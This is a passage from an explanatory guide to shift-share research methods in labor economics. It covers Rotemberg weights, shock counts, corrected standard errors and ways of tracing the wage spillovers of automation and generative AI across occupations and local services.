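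*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) sets out the argument from shocks, which allows places to be on different trends. Suppose a government sets subsidies for hundreds of industries by lottery. A town's exposure is then an average of lottery results, so it is random even if the town was already declining. But there have to be many industries. With only three, the biggest subsidy could easily go by chance to the industry located in the fastest-declining towns.

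*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) advises researchers to rely on shares only when the shares are "tailored" to the question. A city's past share of Mexican immigrants, for example, mostly predicts how many new Mexican immigrants will arrive. Industry shares are "generic," since a town with many furniture jobs is exposed to automation, lumber prices and slumps in homebuilding as well as to Chinese imports. The robot and import studies use much the same job shares to measure two different things. If those shares were valid for measuring the effect of robots because they affected wages only through robots, they couldn't also be valid for measuring the effect of imports. The two studies are therefore compatible only if their causal claims rest on the shocks.

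### Which industries drive the result

A researcher who relies on shares should find out which ones matter most. Rotemberg weights show how much each industry contributes to the estimate:

industry's weight = (national shock × covariance of its job share with exposure) ÷ sum of the same product over all industries

The weights add up to one, though some can be negative. The overall estimate is the weighted average of the estimates from using each industry's share alone. Suppose cars have a weight of 0.7, plastics 0.2 and electronics 0.1, and the separate estimates are −1%, −0.5% and zero. The overall estimate is:

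0.7 × (−1%) + 0.2 × (−0.5%) + 0.1 × 0% = −0.8%

If a collapse in car sales has made the car estimate too negative by 0.5 points, the overall estimate is off by 0.35 points. The same error in electronics would change it by only 0.05 points. The researcher should therefore spend most of the effort checking the car estimate.

In *Online Appendix for Bartik Instruments*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020) calculated these weights for the China study. Five of its 397 industries had about half the total weight: computers, toys and games, audio and video equipment, telephone equipment, and computer accessories. Autor and colleagues had emphasized labor-intensive goods such as shoes and furniture, for which trade was plausibly the main change. But four of these five industries are high-tech, so new technology could also have cut jobs in them.

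The next test is whether places with more of these industries were already on a different path. Research on immigration gives an example of a good result. The 1980 share of Mexican immigrants was unrelated to the pay gap between immigrants and natives in 1980 and 1990 but predicted it in 2000, after a wave of arrivals. The results were worse in the China study, where places with more jobs in toys, audio equipment or telephones had diverged from other places before the import surge. The results for the two computer industries were better, with a sharp drop only in 2007, but they also showed a difference in 1980.

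If every industry's share were valid, different ways of combining them should also give similar estimates. With the original controls, the estimated loss of manufacturing employment ranged from 0.21 to 1.94 percentage points, compared with 0.60 in the original study. The highest figure is too imprecise to be informative, but a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the industries all give the same estimate. This could mean that some shares are invalid, or that imports in different industries, such as toys and computers, had different effects. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't rule out the argument from shares, but they suggest keeping only industries where there is good reason to think that China's own gains drove the imports.

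In the robot study, one industry matters far more. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that carmaking has between 50% and 90% of the Rotemberg weight, depending on the controls. They responded by splitting each place's exposure into robots in carmaking and robots in all other industries:

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers (European measure) | Carmaking | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.46 points | −0.37 points |
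| Hourly wages | −0.91% | −0.72% |
| 95% confidence interval for wages | −1.14% to −0.68% | −1.36% to −0.07% |

The wage effects of robots in the car industry and in other industries are similar, which is evidence that the result doesn't come entirely from the troubles of car towns. But the estimate for other industries is imprecise, and most of the statistical strength of the robot result still comes from cars. When Acemoglu and Restrepo analyzed the 1990s and 2000s as separate periods, the non-car estimate was −1.1%, with a confidence interval that included zero.

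### Testing the shocks

A researcher who relies on shocks first has to count them, and a long list of industries can be misleading if a few large ones dominate. The effective number of shocks takes account of their size:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Each weight is the industry's average share of local jobs, scaled so that the weights add up to one. With four shocks weighted 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the effective number of shocks is 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4. Four equally weighted shocks would give an effective number of 4. In simulations by Borusyak and colleagues, the method still worked well with an effective number of about 20.

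The China study has 794 shocks, one for each manufacturing industry in each of two periods, but the effective number of shocks is about 192. Grouping related industries, which often have similar shocks, lowers the number to 58. Including service jobs as one huge industry with no Chinese imports lowers the effective number to 3.5, because the comparison is then mostly between factories and everything else.

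Controlling for manufacturing's share of local jobs keeps services out of the comparison, but Autor and colleagues measured that share at the start of each period, whereas their instrument used job shares from ten years earlier. Borusyak and colleagues matched the dates, and then also allowed factory towns to have a different trend in each period:

| Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker | Manufacturing employment | Average weekly pay |
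|---|---|---|
| Original controls | −0.60 points | −0.76% |
| Manufacturing share from the matching date | −0.49 points | −0.61% |
| Separate trend for factory towns in each period | −0.27 points | +0.23% |

The last step matters most because Chinese imports grew faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and US manufacturing also shrank faster. The original estimate includes that extra decline in the effect of Chinese imports. The new estimate compares places only within the same period, based on differences in what their factories made, so it excludes the effect of anything that hurt all manufacturers in the 2000s.

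The job loss remains statistically significant, but the wage effect does not, and its confidence interval, about −0.2% to +0.7%, excludes the original estimate. This weakens one of the main pieces of evidence for a wage spillover. The new estimate covers all workers, but most of them work outside manufacturing, which is where Autor and colleagues had found the fall in pay.

The stricter control may remove too much. If Chinese competition damaged American manufacturing as a whole in the 2000s, for example by discouraging investment, the control removes that damage too. Borusyak and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that too many other things happened to manufacturing in that decade to separate out China's part. That seems right, and it means the evidence for lost factory jobs is now much stronger than the evidence for lower local pay.

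The shocks must also be unrelated to other causes of change. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues doubt that they are, since China presumably chose its exports for good reasons. But the choice doesn't have to be random, as long as it is unrelated to whatever else was happening to the same US industries. Researchers can use balance tests to look for signs of trouble, by checking whether the shocks are related to characteristics that existed beforehand. The industries hit hardest by China were similar to others in their earlier wages, use of capital, investment in computers and high-tech equipment, and share of production workers. More exposed places had more foreign-born residents and had gained more factory jobs in the 1970s. Ten of the 12 tests found no significant difference.

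### Why the usual margins of error are too small

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. If researchers underestimate it, they are more likely to find effects that don't exist.

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed how often the usual standard errors lead to false positives. They took the actual changes in employment and pay in 722 commuting zones between 2000 and 2007, along with each zone's mix of industries. They then generated a random shock for each of 396 manufacturing industries, calculated every zone's exposure and tested for an effect, repeating this 30,000 times. Because the shocks were random, a test at the 5% level should have found an effect in about 5% of the samples. With the usual standard errors, it found an effect in up to 55%. For average weekly pay, the rate was 47%, and it was still 34% after allowing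 for similarities between places in the same state.

Places with the same industries have good and bad years together. If lumber prices jump, furniture towns in North Carolina and Mississippi both suffer. But the usual methods treat such places as independent pieces of evidence, or allow for a link only between places in the same state.

Suppose ten towns each depend entirely on furniture, have the same exposure, and see wages fall 1% more than the regression predicts. The usual formula squares each error and adds them up: 10 × 1² = 10. The corrected formula adds first and then squares: 10² = 100. If every industry looked like this, the corrected standard error would be √10, or 3.2, times as large. Most towns have a mix of industries, so the general formula is:

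standard error = √[sum over industries of (shock² × combined error²)] ÷ (sum over places of exposure²)

An industry's combined error is the sum of all places' errors, each multiplied by the industry's share of jobs there. The shocks and exposure are the parts that the controls don't explain. This formula is for a direct regression on exposure, and using exposure as an instrument requires a slightly different denominator. Researchers can also convert the data to one observation per industry and run the regression on those, which gives the same estimate with valid standard errors. Borusyak and colleagues provide software called ssaggregate for this conversion.

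The correction works well with many industries but can fail when one is very large. These are the false-positive rates for the employment rate:

| Shocks | Usual method | Grouped by state | Corrected | Corrected, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 396 industries | 48.5% | 38.1% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| 20 broader industries | 70.6% | 56.1% | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| One very large sector included | 92.0% | 89.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |

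The stricter version calculates the errors as if the true effect were zero (or another value the researcher is testing), which makes it more reliable when there are few industries.

For the China study, the correction widened the confidence intervals by 23% to 66%, and Adão and colleagues still found significant effects. But when Park (2025), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, repeated a study of how Chinese imports affected European elections, its findings were no longer statistically significant under correct procedures.

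The robot study groups its errors by state, so its margins of error are probably too narrow as well. Widening them by 66% would still leave the overall wage effect clearly negative, but widening the interval for industries other than cars by just 23% would make it include zero. The robot data cover only 19 industries, and in the exercise with 20 industries, the estimates varied 3.3 times as much as the state-grouped standard errors implied. If the same were true of the robot study, its 95% interval for wages would run from −1.7% almost to zero. The true correction is probably smaller, because Acemoglu and Restrepo control for much that industries have in common, while the exercise included no controls.

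### The smallest effect a study can find

A study that finds no significant effect may simply be too imprecise to detect one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find in, say, 80% of attempts:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find significant 80% of the time. At the 5% significance level, it is about 2.8 standard errors: an estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of estimates to pass that threshold. If a researcher compares wages in cities with high and low AI exposure, and the standard error of the difference is 0.8%, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.8%, or about 2.2%.

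If AI had lowered wages by 1.5% in the more exposed cities, this study would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time. Even an estimate of zero would have a confidence interval of about −1.6% to +1.6%, so it wouldn't rule out a 1.5% loss, which is $900 a year for someone earning $60,000. The researcher should report the interval instead of writing that AI had no effect.

If the 0.8% standard error comes from the usual formula and the correct standard error is 23% to 66% larger, as in the China study, the minimum detectable effect rises to between 2.8% and 3.7%.

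Low precision can also lead to exaggerated estimates. With a standard error of 0.8%, only estimates of about 1.6% or more are statistically significant. If the true loss is 0.5%, the study will produce a significant estimate only about one time in ten, and that estimate will be at least three times the true loss. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see mainly the exaggerated estimates.

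A test for earlier wage trends with a standard error of 0.8% will usually miss an earlier decline of 1.5%, so passing the test is only weak evidence that wages weren't already falling. Researchers should report how large an earlier trend their test could have detected and compare that with the effect they claim to have found.

### Which argument works for generative AI

In a study of AI and local wages, the shares are each occupation's share of local jobs and the shocks are the occupations' exposure scores. These scores are hard to defend as random because raters gave high scores to tasks such as writing, calculating and coding, which people with college degrees do more often. Graduates' pay and employment were following different trends from other workers' long before ChatGPT.

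A study with hundreds of occupations also has fewer independent shocks than occupations. Accountants, claims clerks and paralegals score high for similar reasons, and a downturn in office work would hurt all of them. If occupations fall into four groups with the weights in the earlier example, a researcher has the equivalent of 2.4 shocks, far below the 20 or so that worked in the simulations.

More years of data can show whether an effect grows, but they wouldn't add more shocks. ChatGPT reached every occupation at the same time, and most exposure scores stay fixed, so cities rank the same by exposure in 2023 as in 2026. Autor and colleagues, by contrast, had two decades in which imports grew at different rates in different industries.

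The remaining argument is the one from shares. A study of generative AI can compare more and less exposed places before and after November 2022, assuming that wages in both would otherwise have moved in parallel. This is an ordinary difference-in-differences study, even if the exposure measure looks like a shift-share. Because occupation shares are as generic as industry shares, the assumption is hard to believe without further evidence. By the standards of Borusyak and colleagues, neither argument easily supports a simple comparison of cities by AI exposure.

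Researchers can make the assumption more believable by comparing places that are otherwise alike. They might compare cities with similar shares of graduates, one specializing in insurance and another in hospitals, although health care has its own trends. They should also test earlier trends separately for the occupations with the most Rotemberg weight, using data from before 2020 because the pandemic distorted the years just before ChatGPT. Tests of earlier trends cannot detect other causes that began at about the same time as ChatGPT, such as higher interest rates or a change in remote work.

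Closer comparisons also reduce precision. If controlling for education halves the spread of AI exposure, the standard error in the example could double to 1.6%, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 4.5%. A researcher may have to choose between a precise estimate that partly reflects education and a less biased one that can detect only very large effects.

Researchers could use the argument from shocks if AI reached different groups of workers at different times for reasons unrelated to their wages, ideally through a lottery. In a study described by Borusyak and colleagues, Franklin and coauthors examined a public works program in Addis Ababa that offered well-paid jobs to poor residents of randomly chosen neighborhoods. They measured each labor market's exposure by the share of its workers who commuted from those neighborhoods, so a district that drew 40% of its workers from them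 had an exposure of 0.4. They found that the program substantially raised private-sector wages, which is a spillover. A large insurer could similarly introduce claims software in randomly chosen offices. Researchers could then track pay at other local employers, such as hospitals, according to how many of their workers usually come from those offices.

### A checklist

A researcher estimating AI's effect on local wages can work through these steps in order:

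1. Decide whether the causal argument rests on the shares or on the shocks, and write down why.
2. Take job shares from before ChatGPT. If they cover only some occupations, control for their total, separately in each period.
3. Calculate the effective number of shocks after grouping related occupations. If it is well below 20, don't rely on the shocks.
4. Calculate the minimum detectable effect before looking at the results. If it is larger than any plausible effect, look for better data or a different comparison.
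5. Calculate Rotemberg weights and name the occupations that drive the estimate.
6. Test for earlier trends and other differences between places. Repeat the tests for the heaviest occupations or, if the argument rests on shocks, for the shocks themselves.
7. Use standard errors that allow for places with similar jobs having similar errors. Then replace the exposure scores with random numbers a few thousand times and check that about 5% of the results are significant.
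8. Estimate the effect again without the heaviest occupation and with different controls, and report every version.
9. Report the confidence interval, and say which losses and gains it doesn't rule out.

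## Tracing wage effects into other occupations

Even an accurate estimate of how AI changed average pay in a city doesn't show which workers lost. If hospital billing clerks earn less because former claims workers are applying for their jobs, the city average combines their loss with changes in the claims workers' pay. To measure the clerks' loss separately, a researcher needs to know which occupations draw on the same workers, and to what extent. Economists infer this from past wage changes, records of moves between occupations, or models that simulate how workers choose occupations.

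### How a shock spreads

Some tasks could go to either of two groups of workers at about the same cost. Suppose software takes over claims work and claims workers' pay falls. Some employers will then find it cheaper to give them tasks that billing clerks used to do. Demand for billing clerks drops, and their pay falls too. Billing clerks then become cheaper than receptionists for some tasks, and receptionists' pay falls in the same way.

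Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, collect the total effects in a propagation matrix:

propagation matrix = (1 − first-round effects)⁻¹

The first-round effects are how much each group's pay responds to a change in another group's pay before anyone else reacts. Inverting the matrix adds up all the later rounds, much as dividing by 1 − 0.2 added up suppliers' losses further up the chain.

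Here is an invented matrix for three occupations. Each number is the percentage fall in pay caused by a 1% shock, meaning a loss of tasks that would lower pay by 1% if the affected workers couldn't take over anyone else's tasks.

| Fall in pay for | 1% shock to A | 1% shock to B | 1% shock to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (claims clerks) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B (billing clerks) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
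| C (barbers) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

A 10% shock to claims clerks lowers their pay by 6%, billing clerks' pay by 2.5% and barbers' pay by 0.5%. Comparing claims clerks with billing clerks gives a loss of 3.5%, and comparing them with barbers gives 5.5%, so each comparison understates the true loss of 6%. Researchers usually look for a comparison group that resembles the affected workers, but the more closely it resembles them, the more of the shock it absorbs.

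The error grows if AI takes tasks from both kinds of clerk. If billing clerks also face a 4% shock, claims clerks lose 7% and billing clerks lose 4.9%. Claims clerks are worse off than they were without the second shock, but the gap between the two groups shrinks to 2.1 percentage points.

Wage effects between groups also depend on the groups' sizes. In the version of the model in *Tasks at work*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, if one group's total earnings are ten times another's, a shock to the larger group changes the smaller group's pay ten times as much as the same shock to the smaller group changes the larger group's pay. But a shock never lowers another group's pay by more than it lowers the pay of the group it hits.

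The example leaves out the productivity effect, which raises everyone's pay. In the full model, automation always raises the average real wage, because the model assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale, and that firms can get as much capital as they want at a fixed price. Researchers can therefore use it to study how gains and losses spread between groups, but not to test whether automation lowered average pay.

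### Estimating the matrix

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. A matrix of how each group competes with every other has 250,000 entries, too many to estimate one by one, so they assumed that competition between two groups depends on how similar their occupations, industries, ages and education are. They then tested whether a group's pay fell more between 1980 and 2016 when automation took tasks from similar groups.

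Automation's ripple effects on wages were large. Without them, white male high school graduates aged 26 to 35 would have lost 13.3% of their real wages to automation. They instead lost 5.5%, because they could compete for other groups' tasks. Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 who hadn't finished high school would have gained 2.6%, but competition from displaced workers turned this into a loss of 3.3%, a wage spillover of almost six percentage points.

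In their later estimates, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a group bears about 45% of a shock to its own tasks and passes the rest on to other groups. These ripple effects cut the average loss from 10.1% to 4.3% among high school graduates, and from 16.2% to 8.1% among people with less education.

These figures depend on the assumption that a group's task losses are unrelated to other causes of wage changes. This is hard to guarantee because the same events often hurt similar people. For example, when inflation erodes the minimum wage, pay falls at once in many groups with little education, and the method could wrongly count part of that fall as a ripple effect.

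It is also unclear which kinds of similarity matter. The 2022 estimates showed competition between people with similar occupations, industries, ages and education. In the later work, similarity between jobs added nothing once the researchers controlled for age and education. The remaining link had an estimated strength of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.22, so the 45% figure is far from exact.

Grouping workers by demographics is a bigger difficulty for AI, because people in the same group can hold jobs that AI affects very differently. A 30-year-old woman with two years of college might be a claims clerk, a dental hygienist or a shop manager. The formulas are also approximations that work best for small changes.

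### Measuring where workers could go

Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2022), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, use a bargaining formula to show how worse outside options lower pay:

wage = β × value of the worker's output + (1 − β) × outside option

Here β is the worker's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Suppose a billing clerk's work is worth $30 an hour to the hospital and β is 0.5. Of the billing clerks who change occupation, 30% go into claims work at $36 an hour, 50% into other office jobs at $20 and 20% into shops at $16. Their outside option is:

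0.3 × $36 + 0.5 × $20 + 0.2 × $16 = $24

The clerk therefore earns $27. If automation lowers pay in claims work by 10%, the outside option falls to $22.92. The clerk's wage then falls by 2%, to $26.46, even though the hospital has not automated anything.

Schubert and colleagues built a measure like this from 16 million US resumes. For each occupation in each metropolitan area, they averaged local pay in other occupations, giving more weight to those that its workers often move into and that are common locally. They then tested whether a higher average was associated with higher pay in the original occupation, across more than 100,000 combinations of occupation and area between 2011 and 2019.

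An economic boom in a city raises pay in both billing and claims work, which would make outside options look more important than they are. To address this, Schubert and colleagues used average pay for the alternative occupations in the rest of the country as an instrument. When claims pay rises nationally, billing clerks should gain more in a city with many insurers than in one with few.

For the median occupation, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of areas by outside options raised pay by about 5%. By comparison, the overall pay gap between areas at the 25th and 75th percentiles of average wages was about 22%.

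In Beaudry and colleagues' model, an unemployed person who looks beyond their old industry is equally likely to get any vacancy in the city, so the loss of a steel mill affects hairdressers as much as truck drivers. Weights based on workers' actual moves are more realistic.

Beaudry and colleagues also had to deal with the reflection problem. The billing clerk's outside option includes claims pay, and the claims worker's includes billing pay, so when both fall it is hard to tell which caused which. The researchers worked out how wages, employment and the mix of industries should move together if their theory was right, and the data didn't contradict it. They also controlled for changes in local demand to keep the effects of lost customers out of the estimate.

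Employers can hold down pay more when people can't easily leave their occupation. In an early version of *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, Schubert and colleagues compared areas where many employers hire for an occupation with areas where a few dominate. Going from the median to the 95th percentile of employer concentration lowered pay by about 7% in the least mobile quarter of occupations, such as nurses and security guards, and hardly at all in the most mobile quarter, such as bank tellers. The estimates aren't stable, however. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2024) revised the paper using a new instrument and put the losses at about 10% for low-mobility occupations and 3% for high-mobility ones.

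To apply this method to AI, a researcher could calculate how exposed an occupation's usual destinations are:

destination exposure = sum of (share of leavers who enter each occupation × that occupation's AI exposure)

The shares of workers who move from one occupation to another should come from resumes written before ChatGPT's release. The researcher would then relate pay in each occupation to its own AI exposure and to its destination exposure, which is the exposure of the occupations its workers move into. If pay fell more in occupations with higher destination exposure, that would be evidence of a spillover.

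The two measures will be closely correlated, because clerks mostly move to other clerical jobs. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error on each is about 67% larger than if they were uncorrelated. Comparing the same occupation across cities helps separate them. Billing clerks do similar work everywhere, but the other jobs open to them are more exposed to AI in cities with many insurers.

### Simulating AI

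Researchers can't yet estimate a propagation matrix for AI from its observed effects on wages, because the technology is still spreading. *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (Koca, 2025) instead simulates those effects with a model of how people choose occupations. The model uses the work histories of 2% of people in Germany from 1998 to 2021.

The histories show what people earned in the occupations they tried, but nobody tries every occupation. Koca therefore groups workers with similar strengths into a limited number of types. If one member of a type has worked as a translator and another as a teacher, their combined records show what that type can earn in each job. Past moves also show how hard it is to switch occupations.

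In the model, AI does the automated tasks for free, and people spend all their time on the rest. If AI takes over a share m of the tasks, each worker's output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − m), so automating 20% of the tasks raises output by 25%. The extra output lowers the price of what the occupation produces. Before anyone changes occupation, and with total output in the economy held fixed, Koca's equations imply:

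new wage ÷ old wage = [1 ÷ (1 − m)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ is the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%. With m at 20%, pay rises by 12% if ρ is 2 and falls by 20% if ρ is 0.5. The value assumed for ρ therefore determines whether the exposed workers' pay initially rises or falls.

People then move to the occupations that suit them best at the new wages. Koca finds that generalists, who do about equally well in many occupations, fare better than specialists. A translator who is much better at translating than at anything else would lose a lot by leaving, while a computer scientist who would also make a good engineer would lose less. But the people who move compete with those already in the jobs they enter.

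Koca's result assumes that skills and switching costs from before generative AI still apply, and that AI's share of the tasks matches a language model's ratings. Results like this depend heavily on the assumptions chosen. Koca reports that Smeets, Tian and Traiberman, using a similar model and Danish data, found that low earners ended up worse off and middle earners gained most. Koca thinks this is mainly because they assume customers can't easily substitute one sector's output for another's.

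Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, make the role of such assumptions explicit. In the simplest version of their model:

change in relative wage = (σ − ψ) ÷ (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative cost

The cost is that of producing the occupation's output, compared with other occupations. σ measures how easily machines replace workers, ψ how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and κ how easily workers change occupation. If new software cuts the relative cost by 10%, the outcomes could be:

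| σ | ψ | κ | Change in the occupation's relative wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −5% |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | −2.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | +2.5% |

In the second row, easier movement halves the relative loss because workers leave the exposed occupation, which spreads the loss to other occupations. Carpena and Galle used past changes in which groups of workers did which jobs to estimate how easily people move between occupations. People moved more readily between two routine occupations, or between two non-routine ones, than from one kind to the other, and older workers generally moved less. In Carpena and Galle's simulation of the spread of language models, real pay rose in every occupation, but least for administrative workers and scientific technicians. The indirect effects on less exposed occupations were substantial.

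AI can also increase competition for a job without displacing anyone, by making the job easier. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and simulate it alongside automation and faster work. In their moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24%. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality, because people with fewer skills can enter jobs they previously couldn't do. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those where relative pay falls most.

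Those figures assume that everyone uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt added the cost of adopting it, which they estimate is higher for less-skilled workers, the predicted fall in the pay ratio was only 15%, and the predicted gain in average wages dropped from 28% to 0.3%. A forecast that changes this much with one change to the model isn't a reliable guide to average wages. The predicted fall in inequality was less sensitive to this change, but it depends on the assumption that AI helps less-skilled workers most, as it has in several experiments. The estimates of how people learn and change jobs also come from a single generation of Americans, who were teenagers or in their early twenties in 1979.

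The main versions of all these models assume competitive labor markets. In them, a billing clerk's pay can fall because more people want the job or because the work becomes less valuable, but not just because the clerk has no better job to move to. If employers' bargaining power matters as much as the outside-option studies suggest, the models leave out part of the spillover.

### Where workers have gone so far

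Early US data suggest that exposed workers are moving less than before. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), an NBER conference paper, uses the monthly Current Population Survey to follow people in and out of work. Between late 2022 and the spring of 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the most exposed occupations, which include programmers, bookkeepers and insurance claims clerks, and by 0.4 points in the less exposed half of the paper's scale.

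The main reason was that unemployed people in the exposed group found jobs more slowly. Layoffs in that group rose only slightly more than in other groups. Moves from one employer to another also fell most in the highly exposed group. From about 2025, exposed workers who stayed with their employer became more likely to report that their duties had changed. Some of the adjustment therefore seems to be happening inside firms, where a count of job changes would miss it.

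If fewer exposed workers are finding new jobs, fewer have moved into other occupations to compete with the people there. But unemployed applicants can still hold down pay, and slow hiring is a sign that workers have worse outside options. These data therefore fit a spillover through weaker bargaining power better than one through new arrivals. Ahn and Carollo also saw signs of recovery in hiring and job changes in the first half of 2026, so the pattern may not last.

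Their wage results are inconclusive. After language models arrived, people who changed jobs still got larger raises if their occupation was more exposed, but smaller ones if their industry advertised more jobs requiring AI skills. Both estimates are imprecise. People also tend to change jobs when they have a good offer, so their raises are weak evidence about the prospects of someone who has lost a job.

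Research on robots suggests that having fewer chances to move to better jobs can do workers lasting harm. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 18 million resumes to estimate an occupation's "career value", the lifetime earnings a person in it can expect, including earnings after moving to other occupations. Suppose a clerk earning $45,000 has a 20% chance of moving to a $65,000 job next year, so expected pay that year is $49,000. If the chance falls to 10%, expected pay drops to $47,000, although the clerk's current wage hasn't changed.

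Using European robot adoption as an instrument, Petrova and colleagues found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages explained two-thirds of the loss. The other third came from a smaller chance of moving into better-paid occupations, which a study of current wages alone would miss. College graduates and people in occupations with no direct exposure to robots also had losses, and the losses were largest for workers with 6 to 20 years of experience.

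Career values can also mislead because they project a whole working life from the job changes people make in one period. A temporary hiring slump can therefore look like a permanent loss of opportunity.

### Catching the effect in the jobs they enter

None of this research directly shows workers displaced by AI lowering pay in the occupations they join. To show that, a researcher would need an event that displaced workers for reasons unrelated to the jobs they entered, such as a national insurer automating claims offices in some cities before others. Resumes from before the automation would show which jobs claims workers usually move into. The researcher could then track the pay of people who already held those jobs, to avoid composition bias.

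Suppose existing billing clerks' pay rises by 1% in the cities where the insurer automated claims work and by 4% elsewhere. For dental assistants, an occupation that claims workers rarely enter, the increases are 3% and 4%. Pay growth in the automated cities is therefore 3 percentage points lower for billing clerks and 1 point lower for dental assistants. The extra 2 points for billing clerks suggest that automation lowered pay in the jobs claims workers usually move into. The 1-point shortfall that both groups share could come from weaker local spending.

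That 2% could still have more than one cause, so the researcher would also need to look at hiring:

| In the billing clerks' occupation | Displaced workers compete for jobs | Outside options get worse | AI also takes over billing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of existing clerks | Falls | Falls | Often falls |
| Arrivals from claims work | Rise | Little change | Little change or fall |
| Total employment | Rises | Little change or rises slightly | Often falls |

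If pay fell while arrivals and employment rose, that would be good evidence of competition from displaced workers. AI could also produce this pattern by making billing easier, as in Althoff and Reichardt's model, but the pattern should then appear in every city, including those where the insurer hadn't yet automated.

The closest existing example is Lorentzen's study of Norwegian workers displaced after a fall in the price of oil. According to Carpena and Galle, Lorentzen found that uneven ripple effects had a significant influence on the distribution of wages. An oil slump also reduces local spending, so researchers have to separate that effect from the ripple effects, as they do with AI.

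Registers like Denmark's are well suited to this test, whereas the US survey that Ahn and Carollo used provides only one 12-month wage change per person. Even with good records, one city may not be enough to detect the effect. In the hypothetical city, pay in a group of 20,000 jobs fell by 2.5% when all 1,000 displaced claims workers entered it. If only half entered, pay would fall by 1.25%, and a study with a standard error of 0.8% would probably miss the drop. Combining four independent events of that size would halve the standard error and lower the minimum detectable effect to about 1.1%.

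## Tracing wage effects into local services and neighboring places

When AI automation leaves local customers with less to spend, barbers can lose income. Records of moves between occupations won't show this loss, because insurance claims workers, for example, rarely become barbers. A researcher can instead check whether pay for workers whose own tasks AI barely touches, such as barbers, cooks and roofers, grows more slowly in places where many other residents' jobs are exposed to AI.

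### The basic test

Each observation is one occupation in one place:

change in pay = spillover effect × exposure of other local workers + national change for that occupation + controls + everything else

Suppose barbers' pay rises by 4% in a city where other workers have an average exposure of 0.3, and by 3% in a city where the average is 0.4. If the cities are otherwise alike, the spillover effect is a reduction of 1 percentage point in barbers' pay growth for each additional 0.1 of exposure.

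An occupation fixed effect absorbs the national change in each occupation's pay, so the regression compares barbers with barbers in other cities, and roofers with roofers. A city-by-year fixed effect would remove the spillover, so the researcher has to control separately for other local influences. These include earlier pay trends, the share of graduates, the minimum wage (which matters most for cooks) and remote work, which took customers from downtown barbers before ChatGPT existed. Controlling for current rents, unemployment or population would be a mistake, because AI may have changed them, and any such change is part of the spillover.

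Using several occupations helps because raters gave barbers a surprisingly high exposure score and because occupations differ in how easily displaced workers can enter them. Barbers usually need a license, so a fall in their pay mostly points to lost spending. Restaurants hire cooks with little training, so cooks' pay could also fall because former clerks apply for the jobs. Comparing restaurant cooks with cooks at a local factory that ships frozen meals nationwide would help separate these two causes, since both groups face the new applicants but only the restaurants depend on local customers.

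### Local multipliers

Most evidence on the size of these effects concerns jobs, not pay. A local multiplier is the number of local service jobs gained or lost with each job gained or lost in the tradable sector, which sells to customers elsewhere. Car plants and offices that handle claims from all over the country are part of the tradable sector, but bakeries mostly aren't.

The best-known estimates come from the economist Enrico Moretti, who in 2010 compared job growth across US cities between 1980 and 2000. The calculation is:

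multiplier = (% change in service jobs ÷ % change in tradable jobs) × (service jobs ÷ tradable jobs)

If 1% more tradable jobs brings 0.4% more service jobs, and a city has four service jobs for every tradable one, the multiplier is 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 service jobs for each new tradable job, which is about what Moretti found.

Later estimates are mostly lower. Van Dijk, in *Local Employment Multipliers in U.S. cities*, reworked Moretti's study and got 1.02, attributing the difference to five of Moretti's assumptions. In another replication, *Local multipliers in United States cities*, van Dijk used a different instrument and got 0.84. Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, included less populous regions and used finer industry categories, and found half a service job per tradable job. But Jones and Yang (2018), in *Regional job multipliers*, estimated 1.6 for Ohio counties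 over ten years. Their estimates over one and three years were lower, so a study of AI's first few years may measure only part of the effect.

A multiplier also doesn't show who gets the service jobs. *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* reports that in US cities these jobs went mainly to workers from other regions, with no significant gain for existing residents. If newcomers fill most of the jobs in a boom and fewer arrive in a slump, local barbers' pay may change little in either case.

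### After a mass layoff

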